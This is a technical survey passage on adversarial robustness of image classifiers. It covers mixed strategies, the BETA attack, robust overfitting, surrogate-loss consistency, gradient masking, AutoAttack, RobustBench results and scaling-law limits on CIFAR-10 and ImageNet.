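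Players who keep cycling can still reach an equilibrium on average. If a defender alternates between A and B, drawing one of its past choices at random gives the even mixture. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some learning rules approach equilibrium payoffs on average in zero-sum games, and another proof that the strategies can keep cycling as this happens. Averaging the parameters of successive networks does not give such a mixture, because it produces one fixed network.

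The algorithm of García Trillos and García Trillos uses mixtures throughout, keeping many weighted sets of parameters and many weighted attacked copies of each example. At every step, it moves each parameter set and attacked copy along its gradient and shifts weight towards those doing better than average. They prove that, with enough copies and time, an idealised version approaches an approximate equilibrium. The proof needs regularity conditions, including gradients that are bounded and change gradually.

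### Mixtures of classifiers under attack

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10. They trained one against 20-step PGD and trained the other normally on adversarial examples made for the first. The mixture uses the PGD-trained network with probability 0.8. They tested it with a version of PGD that attacks both networks at once, weighted by their probabilities. The mixture had 55% robust accuracy and 80% clean accuracy, compared with 42% and 83% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 26% to 40%.

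The CIFAR-10 figure is almost certainly too high. If the first network in the mixture is as robust as the single network, an attacker can ignore the second network and reduce the first's accuracy to 42%. Even if the second network classifies every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy is only 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. The adapted attack did worse than this simple one, so it must have missed perturbations that work. The second network probably also fails on many images, since it was trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples and not on attacks against itself. If the attacker could fool it every time, the mixture's accuracy could be as low as 33.6%, well below the single network's 42%.

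Meunier and colleagues trained every network in their mixtures on attacks against the whole mixture, and adjusted the probabilities during training. They tested mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, using stronger adapted attacks with two losses, 100 steps and five restarts. Robust accuracy was only a little over one percentage point higher than with standard adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell no further. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and cautioned that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

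In the game with A and B, a mixture halves the loss because the two classifiers fail under opposite perturbations. But networks with the same design and similar training tend to fail on the same adversarial examples, so one perturbation often fools all of these networks.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, therefore combined defences that differ much more, including adversarially trained networks and systems that randomly transform the image. On average, the best attack on one defence fooled the others only 21.6% of the time. They tabulated how each attack performed against each defence and used linear programming to solve the table as a finite zero-sum game. They report a 37.3% increase in robustness on CIFAR-10 over any single defence they tested, the best of which had 52% robust accuracy.

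The solution of a finite game is optimal only against the attacks in its payoff table. One of the defences, Trash is Treasure, had looked strong because an earlier attack designed for randomised systems succeeded against it at most 20% of the time. A new attack by Rathbun and colleagues cut the accuracy of one version of the defence from 90.1% to 8.6%. A mixture of defences computed before that attack existed would probably have used Trash is Treasure far too often.

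## The case for giving attacker and defender different objectives

The true payoff for both players in adversarial training is the zero-one loss, because an attack either produces a wrong answer or fails. This loss has no useful gradient, so the attacker and defender both use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution is sound for the defender but a mistake for the attacker, so the two should optimise different functions.

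### Why a high loss can be the wrong target

Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so a defender who brings it close to zero also brings the error close to zero. An attacker who raises the bound, however, may leave the error unchanged.

Suppose an attacker can choose between two altered versions of an image that has ten possible labels. On the first, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The correct label is still the most probable, so the attack fails, but the loss is 2.21. On the second, the correct label gets 0.49 and one wrong label gets 0.51, so the attack succeeds, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first version and misses the adversarial example.

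These two lists of probabilities don't show that one classifier could produce both within one ball. Robey and colleagues also give a complete example with a linear classifier, three classes and two input features, x₁ and x₂. The classifier computes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ and converts them into probabilities. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

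| Attacker's aim | Best perturbation | Scores afterwards | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.80) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Highest score for one wrong class, relative to the correct one | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

In this three-class example, cross-entropy rises when either wrong class's score increases relative to the correct class's. The first attacker, which maximizes cross-entropy, therefore moves the input directly between the two wrong classes, and neither score exceeds the correct class's. The second attacker accepts a lower score for one wrong class so that the other can exceed the correct class's. The first attack fails here even though it finds the exact maximum of its objective, so a better search wouldn't help.

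### BETA, one search for each wrong label

Write Mⱼ for the lead of wrong label j, meaning its score minus the score of the correct label. Ties aside, the classifier is wrong exactly when the largest lead is above zero. The attacker can therefore solve

max over δ in S of max over j ≠ y of Mⱼ(x + δ).

The attacker can search for the allowed perturbation that gives any wrong class the largest lead in score over the correct class. If that lead is positive, the perturbation fools the classifier. If it isn't, no allowed perturbation does. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier. Unlike the zero-one loss, the lead has gradients that an attack can follow.

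The BETA attack (for "best targeted attack") keeps a separate perturbation for each wrong label. At every step, it moves each perturbation in the direction that increases that label's lead and projects it back into the ball. After the last step, it selects the perturbation with the largest lead. The defender then takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce the cross-entropy at that perturbation. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximizes the lead while the defender minimizes the cross-entropy.

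The attacker has to run a separate search for every wrong label. With ten classes, a ten-step attack needs 90 gradient computations instead of 10, so each training update takes about eight times as much computation as with ten-step PGD. On ImageNet, it would take 999 searches per image. Robey and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and describe a variant that trains on all the perturbations, weighted by their leads, instead of discarding all but the one with the largest lead.

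BETA did well as a way of testing finished classifiers. With 30 steps and a single restart, it gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, and it was about five times faster on average. But a 2019 paper by Gowal and colleagues, which Robey and colleagues cite, had already found that attacks are more accurate when they target each wrong label, as BETA does. One of AutoAttack's components, a targeted version of PGD, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks when it also ran for 30 steps.

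### What happened in training

The training experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For each method, Robey and colleagues tested the final checkpoint and the one that did best on held-out images. MART is a method related to TRADES that gives extra weight to images the classifier gets wrong. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training | Clean (best) | PGD, best → last | BETA, best → last | AutoPGD, best → last |
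|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% → 39.9% | 43.6% → 40.2% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.9% → 42.3% | 44.3% → 41.0% | 43.3% → 41.3% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 49.1% → 41.1% | 44.8% → 41.2% | 45.0% → 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% → 45.4% | 44.5% → 44.4% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 50.0% → 48.7% | 46.9% → 45.9% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

*Accuracy under ten-step PGD, ten-step BETA and AutoPGD.*

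Under a ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at its last, while that of the network trained with ten-step BETA fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. The two networks were much closer at their best checkpoints. Under AutoPGD, PGD and BETA training were equally accurate, and 20-step BETA beat MART by 0.3 points, but it used twice as many steps as MART and ran nine searches in each step. Ten-step BETA had 1.7 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training.

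A stable last checkpoint is a small benefit for eight times the computation, because a defender can save the best checkpoint instead. The table also has no AutoAttack scores for these networks, although the same paper used AutoAttack on the nine others.

AutoPGD should be a stronger attack than ordinary PGD, but the last PGD-trained checkpoint has 42.6% accuracy in the AutoPGD column and only 39.9% under ordinary PGD. True robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any single attack, so 42.6% is an overestimate. If we use the most damaging attack on each checkpoint, including a 40-step PGD run not shown above, accuracy with PGD training fell from 43.6% to 39.5%, a smaller decline than the PGD column shows.

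### How far the objection reaches

Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the leads:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(Mⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. With two classes there is only one lead, and the loss rises whenever the lead does. The attacker who maximises cross-entropy and the attacker who maximises the lead then want the same perturbation. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it would even take the same steps. For a two-way decision such as spam or not spam, the objection to cross-entropy attacks disappears.

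With K classes, a classifier that labels an input correctly gives the correct label a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most ln K. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2. If the highest loss in the ball is above ln K, the perturbation that reaches it must fool the classifier, and if the highest loss is below ln 2, there is no adversarial example. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an existing adversarial example only when the highest loss is between these values. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet, so the objection is stronger when there are many classes. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero, but this requires the number of classes to grow without limit.

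They also claim that using a surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the trained classifier's robustness, but this is too strong. If the worst-case cross-entropy is small, the ln 2 bound still limits the worst-case error, whichever perturbation produced the highest loss. BETA's objective gives a tighter bound of the same kind. In the example with ten labels, the zero-one loss under the best attack is 1. Dividing the cross-entropy by ln 2 gives an upper bound of 3.18 for the cross-entropy attacker's choice and 1.03 for BETA's. A tighter bound is useful, especially since typical losses under attack are too high for the standard one to be informative.

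Neither guarantee holds if the search is incomplete. The proof for BETA assumes that the attacker finds the largest lead in the whole ball, which for a neural network is as hard to verify as finding the largest cross-entropy. BETA may still miss fewer adversarial examples in practice. It reduced the accuracy of the best PGD-trained checkpoint to 43.6%, compared with 45.9% for 40 steps of PGD, though BETA's nine searches also give it more chances to succeed than PGD's single search.

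Separate objectives also have a theoretical drawback for the defender. Under Danskin's theorem, the defender can treat the perturbation as fixed during an update because the attacker has maximised the same loss that the defender is lowering. In BETA, the attacker maximises a different objective, so when a small change in θ shifts the best perturbation, that shift can change the cross-entropy if there are more than two classes. BETA training ignores this effect. The omission may do little harm, since PGD training works well even though it doesn't fully satisfy the conditions of Danskin's theorem either.

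### Robust overfitting

BETA's most striking result was its stable last checkpoint, because adversarial training normally leads to robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks and then declines as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Ordinary networks can usually keep training without doing worse on new images.

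The peak usually comes just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Rice and colleagues cut the rate after 100 and 150 epochs in their CIFAR-10 run. They found the same pattern on four datasets and in two norms.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, end of training | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
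| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

*Robust test accuracy. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.*

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack on held-out images. With 1,000 images held out, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight.

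Early stopping also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training in the earlier comparison. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy was 49.4%, well below the reported 56.6%. When they stopped PGD training early, it reached 57.7% with the same network design and the same 20-step attack.

Other standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out a patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), all left lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did. Larger networks were more robust, but their robust accuracy also declined during training. The exception was extra data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, although accuracy then fluctuated so much between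 epochs that the average at the end was only 52.9%.

### Is the attacker's objective to blame?

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong surrogate for the attacker, because the decline in robust accuracy almost vanished when they changed the attacker's objective. But if cross-entropy attacks were the cause, the decline should persist in any method that keeps them.

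Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, had a different explanation and a method that tests this prediction. They found that robust overfitting never occurred during training unless they cut the learning rate, and that it began immediately whenever they did. Smaller updates let the network fit finer details of its training data, including the attacker's perturbations.

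To see how this could do damage, suppose the attacker alters a training photograph of a dog by adding faint patterns that the network associates with cats. Before the cut, the network often gets such images wrong. Afterwards, it memorises the right answer and so learns to associate these cat patterns with dogs. Real cats in the test set have the same patterns, so an attacker can now more easily make the network call them dogs.

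Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this account. They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Accuracy on these images stayed below 25% without the cut, but with it the network got most of them right. With the cut, a network that had often mistaken dogs for cats in training also became more likely to mistake cats for dogs under attack at test time, a link that did not appear without the cut.

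Leaving the learning rate alone is a poor solution, because cutting it also produces the peak in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues tried several gentler schedules, and each had a lower peak and still overfitted. Wang and colleagues developed ReBAT, which makes a smaller cut and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those made with a running average of its parameters. They kept ordinary PGD on cross-entropy as the attacker, and compared ReBAT with several other methods on CIFAR-10.

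| Training | Small network, best → final | Wide network, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.5% → 42.3% | 51.9% → 45.9% |
| TRADES | 48.1% → 46.4% | 52.8% → 45.6% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 49.9% → 43.8% | 52.7% → 46.3% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.8% → 49.4% | 53.6% → 53.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% → 49.9% | 53.3% → 53.4% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% → 51.2% | 54.8% → 54.8% |

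*Robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.*

Distillation trains a network on another network's output probabilities as well as on the labels. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the network's weights, along with the image, in a direction that raises the loss. Like ReBAT, both nearly eliminate robust overfitting without changing the attacker's objective. So cross-entropy attacks can't cause robust overfitting on their own, even if changing them is one way to prevent it.

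BETA may have prevented robust overfitting by being a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues also suppressed it by giving the attacker a bigger budget after the learning-rate cut, which made the perturbations harder for the network to memorise. The comparison is only suggestive, because they raised the budget, whereas BETA searches the same ball more thoroughly. Training on a two-class problem would be a cleaner test, because PGD and BETA have the same objective there, so any robust overfitting would need a cause other than the attacker's objective.

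The decline depends on the size of the budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports a milder decline at 2/255 than at 8/255. Wang and colleagues found that the decline was worst at about 10/255 and milder at larger budgets. Their explanation is that a weak attacker adds little worth memorising, while a very strong one adds patterns that the network can't memorise.

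Other researchers look for the cause in the data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that robust learning can need many more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple settings, which fits the gain that Rice's group got from extra images. Noisy labels may also contribute, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* lists softening the labels of attacked images as one remedy. A shortage of data and memorised perturbations could both contribute, since a network with fewer examples has less to memorise.

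### Is cross-entropy right for the defender?

Robey and colleagues treat the defender's use of cross-entropy as settled because it works for ordinary classification. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for any sequence of classifiers, the error rate approaches its minimum whenever the expected surrogate loss does. Cross-entropy is consistent on clean data but can be inconsistent under attack.

Suppose two inputs, a and b, are close enough that the attacker can turn either into the other, and each is equally likely to have the label +1 or −1. The defender does best by giving the same answer for both, which is wrong half the time. A classifier that answers +1 for a and −1 for b is always wrong under attack, because the attacker can choose whichever input gets the wrong answer.

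The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the score multiplied by the true label. The ramp loss is 1 − s, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Error under attack | Logistic loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score +0.01 for a, −0.01 for b | 100% | 0.698 | 1.00 |
| Score +1 for both | 50% | 0.813 | 0.50 |

The logistic loss is lower for the classifier that is always wrong. Its minimum here is 0.693, reached when both inputs score zero, and scores of ±0.01 come very close to that. Shrinking the scores further brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum while the error stays at 100%. The ramp loss ranks the two classifiers correctly.

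The logistic loss fails because it is convex, so when the labels are evenly split, hedging with scores near zero keeps the average loss at or near its minimum. For two classes, Frank and Niles-Weed proved in 2023 that a loss is consistent under attack on every distribution only if, for some s, the average of its values at s and −s is lower than its value at zero. No convex loss meets this condition. The ramp loss does, but it is flat for badly misclassified inputs, so those inputs contribute no gradient during training.

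This result followed several years of argument over a related property called calibration, which imposes the same requirement on each input separately. Robey and colleagues report that Bao et al. (2020) and, later, Meunier et al. claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. In 2021, Awasthi et al. disputed parts of the earlier analysis and extended the results beyond linear classifiers. Calibration and consistency are equivalent on clean data, but under attack the inputs affect one another, as a and b do, so checking each one separately can miss the problem.

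Frank showed in 2024 that convex losses can still be consistent on some datasets. Under some conditions on the data, they are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is, in a certain sense, unique. In the example above, it isn't unique because always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good. Such ties are less likely when the classes are far apart and clearly labelled.

BETA doesn't fix the problem in the example, because with only two labels its attacker behaves just like the cross-entropy attacker. The fault is in the defender's objective, which Robey and colleagues left unchanged. They suggest a consistency analysis of BETA as future work.

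### Attackers with costs and defenders with false alarms

Another reason to give the players different objectives is that they have different things to lose in practice. An attacker may lose an account when caught, while a defender is harmed by blocking honest users. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) suggests that games with separately defined objectives could be more realistic for this reason.

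*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) analyses a game in which attacker and defender have different objectives. Each user has a known probability of being an attacker. The attacker chooses a type of attack and collects its reward even if the defender detects it, but detection brings a penalty. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also incurs a penalty for every honest user flagged by mistake.

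Suppose there are nine honest users for every attacker, the defender loses 1 for each false alarm, and an attacker loses 4 if detected. A small attack earns the attacker 1 and a large one earns 3. One honest user in ten looks like a large attacker, and the rest look like small ones. At the equilibrium, the defender flags half of the behaviour that looks like a large attack and nothing else. The attacker then expects 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 from a large attack, the same as from a small one, and makes large attacks 22.5% of the time. At that rate, flagging all behaviour that looks like a large attack would gain the defender 4 × 0.225 = 0.9 per attacker and lose 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to false alarms.

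The payoffs don't add up to zero, because false alarms reduce the defender's payoff without increasing the attacker's. Suppose we added the defender's loss from false alarms to the attacker's payoff. That loss depends only on the defender's choice, so adding it wouldn't change which attack is best. The defender's payoff would also stay the same. Both players would have the same best responses as before, and the new game would be zero-sum. Dritsoula and colleagues use this equivalence to compute all the equilibria.

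A game can therefore have payoffs that don't sum to zero and still have the same equilibrium strategies as a zero-sum game. The penalty for false alarms still matters, because without it the defender would flag everyone. In the equilibria that Dritsoula and colleagues found, the defender generally picks a threshold at random and flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than that threshold. The attacker mostly imitates honest users, but only in the range where the rewards are high.

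The same reasoning applies to an attacker who incurs a penalty for each perturbation, as in the game of Pinot and colleagues. Crediting that penalty to the defender wouldn't change the defender's best response to a given attack. This no longer holds if the defender moves first, because the defender's choice can then influence which attack follows, and so how large the credit is. The false-alarm bonus can affect the attacker's choice when the attacker moves first, because the attack can then influence how many honest users the defender flags.

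Some differences in objectives can't be removed this way. A spammer gets nothing from a message that the filter blocks, so the spammer's reward depends on both players' choices. Dritsoula and colleagues say their model doesn't fit this case. They also assume the detection cost is the same for every attack, which rules out tax fraud, where the fine usually depends on the amount.

Once the objectives really differ, the order of play matters, and so does the attacker's choice between attacks that are equally good for it. In a zero-sum game, two such attacks are equally bad for the defender, but in other games one may be much worse than the other. A pessimistic defender plans for the worst of the attacks that the attacker might choose.

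*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate rewards to train language models. An attacker model writes queries and a defender model answers them. Each maximizes its own reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The defender trains on the attacker's queries while the attacker is also learning.

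## How robust the trained classifiers are

Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but when an attack finds nothing, a better search might still have succeeded.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Gradient masking made many early estimates of robustness far too high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. All nine were said to resist white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker.

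*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways that defences obscure the gradient. Some shatter it with a step that has no usable slope. Others randomise the network or the input, so the gradient changes between runs. The rest run the network several times in a chain, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

Some defences make the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the prediction but leaving it out when computing the gradient. Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

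Researchers continued to publish ineffective defences after the warning. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard includes four from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10, which is no better in practice than an undefended network.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, in 2020. It needs no tuning, so the measured robustness depends less on how hard a defence's inventors try to break their own work.

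| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| AutoPGD on cross-entropy | Takes PGD steps and shortens them when progress stalls |
| Targeted AutoPGD | Aims at one wrong label at a time, with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong label |
| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the classifier's outputs |

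Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large number can mask its gradient. If the correct label's score is 200 higher than every other, the wrong labels have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which round to zero in single precision. The cross-entropy gradient then vanishes, although the predictions are as easy to change as before. The second attack divides the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score by another gap between scores, so the multiplication cancels out. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose masking that defeats the other three.

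An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The *RobustBench* documentation, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of the clean images correctly. AutoPGD on cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of these, and AutoPGD with the scale-free loss fooled it on one more. That left 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, correctly classified, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

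The effect on published results was moderate for adversarially trained networks. TRADES fell from 56.6% to 53.1%, and Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network fell from 58% to 53.4%.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. These rules exclude mixed strategies, which can help a defender in theory, but they also exclude most defences that hinder AutoAttack without making the classifier more robust. Anyone can submit an adaptive attack designed for a particular defence, and Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to show each classifier's lowest accuracy under any known attack.

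### Measured and certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier provably labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound, so a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy measured under attack.

Robustness can be proved by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.5, and the network's design guarantees that this lead falls by at most 10 per unit of ℓ∞ distance. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.05 can change the answer, which covers a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. If the lead is only 0.2, the guaranteed distance is 0.02 and the proof fails at that budget, even though there may be no adversarial example within it.

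In 2023, the best deterministic certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 41.78%, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. The best accuracy measured under attack that year was about 71%. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap of nearly 30 points doesn't measure the uncertainty about either network's robustness. Networks designed to make robustness provable usually give up some accuracy.

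### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result is now almost 30 points higher.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
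| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Images from a newer generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | More generated images and a larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*Budget of 8/255. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic design.*

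In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images in a series of small steps. With no outside photographs, they reached 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.58 points more than the previous best result without outside data. They also beat the networks that had used outside photographs.

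Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record of 73.71%, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes they give for similar networks. They trained it on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The real training set has 50,000 images.

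*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure, 75.28% under AutoAttack. It modifies the record network without retraining it from the start, adding operations that suppress small variations of its internal features around their averages. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the modified network first.

RobustBench's table gives the MeanSparse network 73.10%, less than the 73.71% of the network it was built from. All six MeanSparse networks in the tables, across three datasets, score slightly below the same networks without MeanSparse. The table doesn't give a reason, but the most likely explanation is that somebody found a stronger attack and that the apparent gain was partly gradient masking, since suppressing variation also flattens the gradient. 73.71% is therefore the safer figure to call the record.

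Progress has slowed, or at least fewer people are submitting results. All 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel took from this leaderboard in 2026 date from 2024 or earlier. The record network's clean accuracy is about one percentage point below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and nearly six points below that of the best undefended classifiers, which reach 99.5%.

### What size, data and averaging each contribute

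The networks in the history above differ in several ways at once. Some pairs on the leaderboard come closer to isolating a single change.

| Change | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, no extra data | 34-20 to 70-16 | 56.8% → 57.1% |
| Larger network, extra photographs | 28-10 to 70-16 | 62.8% → 65.9% |
| Larger network, generated images | 28-10 to 70-16 | 67.3% → 70.7% |
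| Adding extra photographs | 70-16 | 57.1% → 65.9% |
| Older generator to newer generator | 70-16 | 66.1% → 70.7% |
| Weight averaging | 34-R | 61.6% → 62.5% |

*All networks are WideResNets, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.*

Data made the largest difference. Extra photographs added almost nine points to the same network, and switching to a newer generator added another four or five, although that comparison is between two research groups with different training recipes. A larger network added about three points when extra data was plentiful and almost nothing when it wasn't, though the network without extra data started out wider, so its size increased less. Because part of the benefit of size depends on the data, these gains can't simply be added up.

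Weight averaging added about one point here, much less than it added to plain PGD training in the tests of fast training methods.

Generated images help even though the generator learned from the same small dataset, because they supply millions of plausible points between the real images. The classifier has to resist attacks around all of these points and can't memorise each perturbation. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on generated images alone reached 71.7% robust accuracy, higher than any earlier network.

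### ImageNet at 4/255

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen by a similar amount. A ResNet-50 from 2019 has 62.6% clean and 29.2% robust accuracy at the usual budget. The current leader, a transformer called Swin-L with about 197 million parameters, has 78.6% and 59.7%. It was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Another Swin-L trained without this method has nearly the same accuracy, at 78.9% and 59.6%. The difference in robust accuracy is six of the 5,000 test images.

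Both have higher clean accuracy than an undefended ResNet-50, which scores 76.5% on clean images and 0% under attack. But when Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images.

Newer designs account for much of the rise, and size for some of it. In the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks, the smallest adversarially trained version reached 49.5% robust accuracy and the largest reached 57.7%. The smallest ConvNeXt was well ahead of the best ResNet-50, which reached 35.0%, but it also had a newer training recipe. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can trade a little robustness for higher clean accuracy, and one such combination has 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy.

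### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If larger networks and more images keep helping, one could hope to solve the problem with enough computation. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data.

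The quality of the generated images affects both B and E. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality with FID, a score for how far a set of generated images is from real ones, where zero is perfect. In one version of their law, the remaining loss is proportional to (1 + FID) raised to a small fitted power. This loss is 0.56 for a good generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

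The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times more computation, each should be about ten times larger. By this standard, the record holder of 2023 was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters (79 million) beat it by about a point with the same training computation.

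Further growth looks far less promising, because robust accuracy in the fitted scaling law levels off near 90%. Even reaching the estimated human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times the computation used to set the record. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

The prediction that scaling alone won't be enough seems fairly safe, since it would hold even if the fitted constants were far off. The exact ceiling is less certain because it comes from extending the curve far beyond any trained network, and all the networks were WideResNets trained with TRADES. A better design or training method could change every constant in the formula, including E.

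### Did people do any better?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the ceiling was real by having three people and the AI model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their record network. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. GPT-4's accuracy under the same assumption is 85.31%.

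They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest had become too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

Sharif and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether 8/255 was a small enough budget for CIFAR-10. This study suggests that it is too large for about 7% of the test images, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people can also see, because these networks are unaffected by much of the faint noise that fools ordinary ones.

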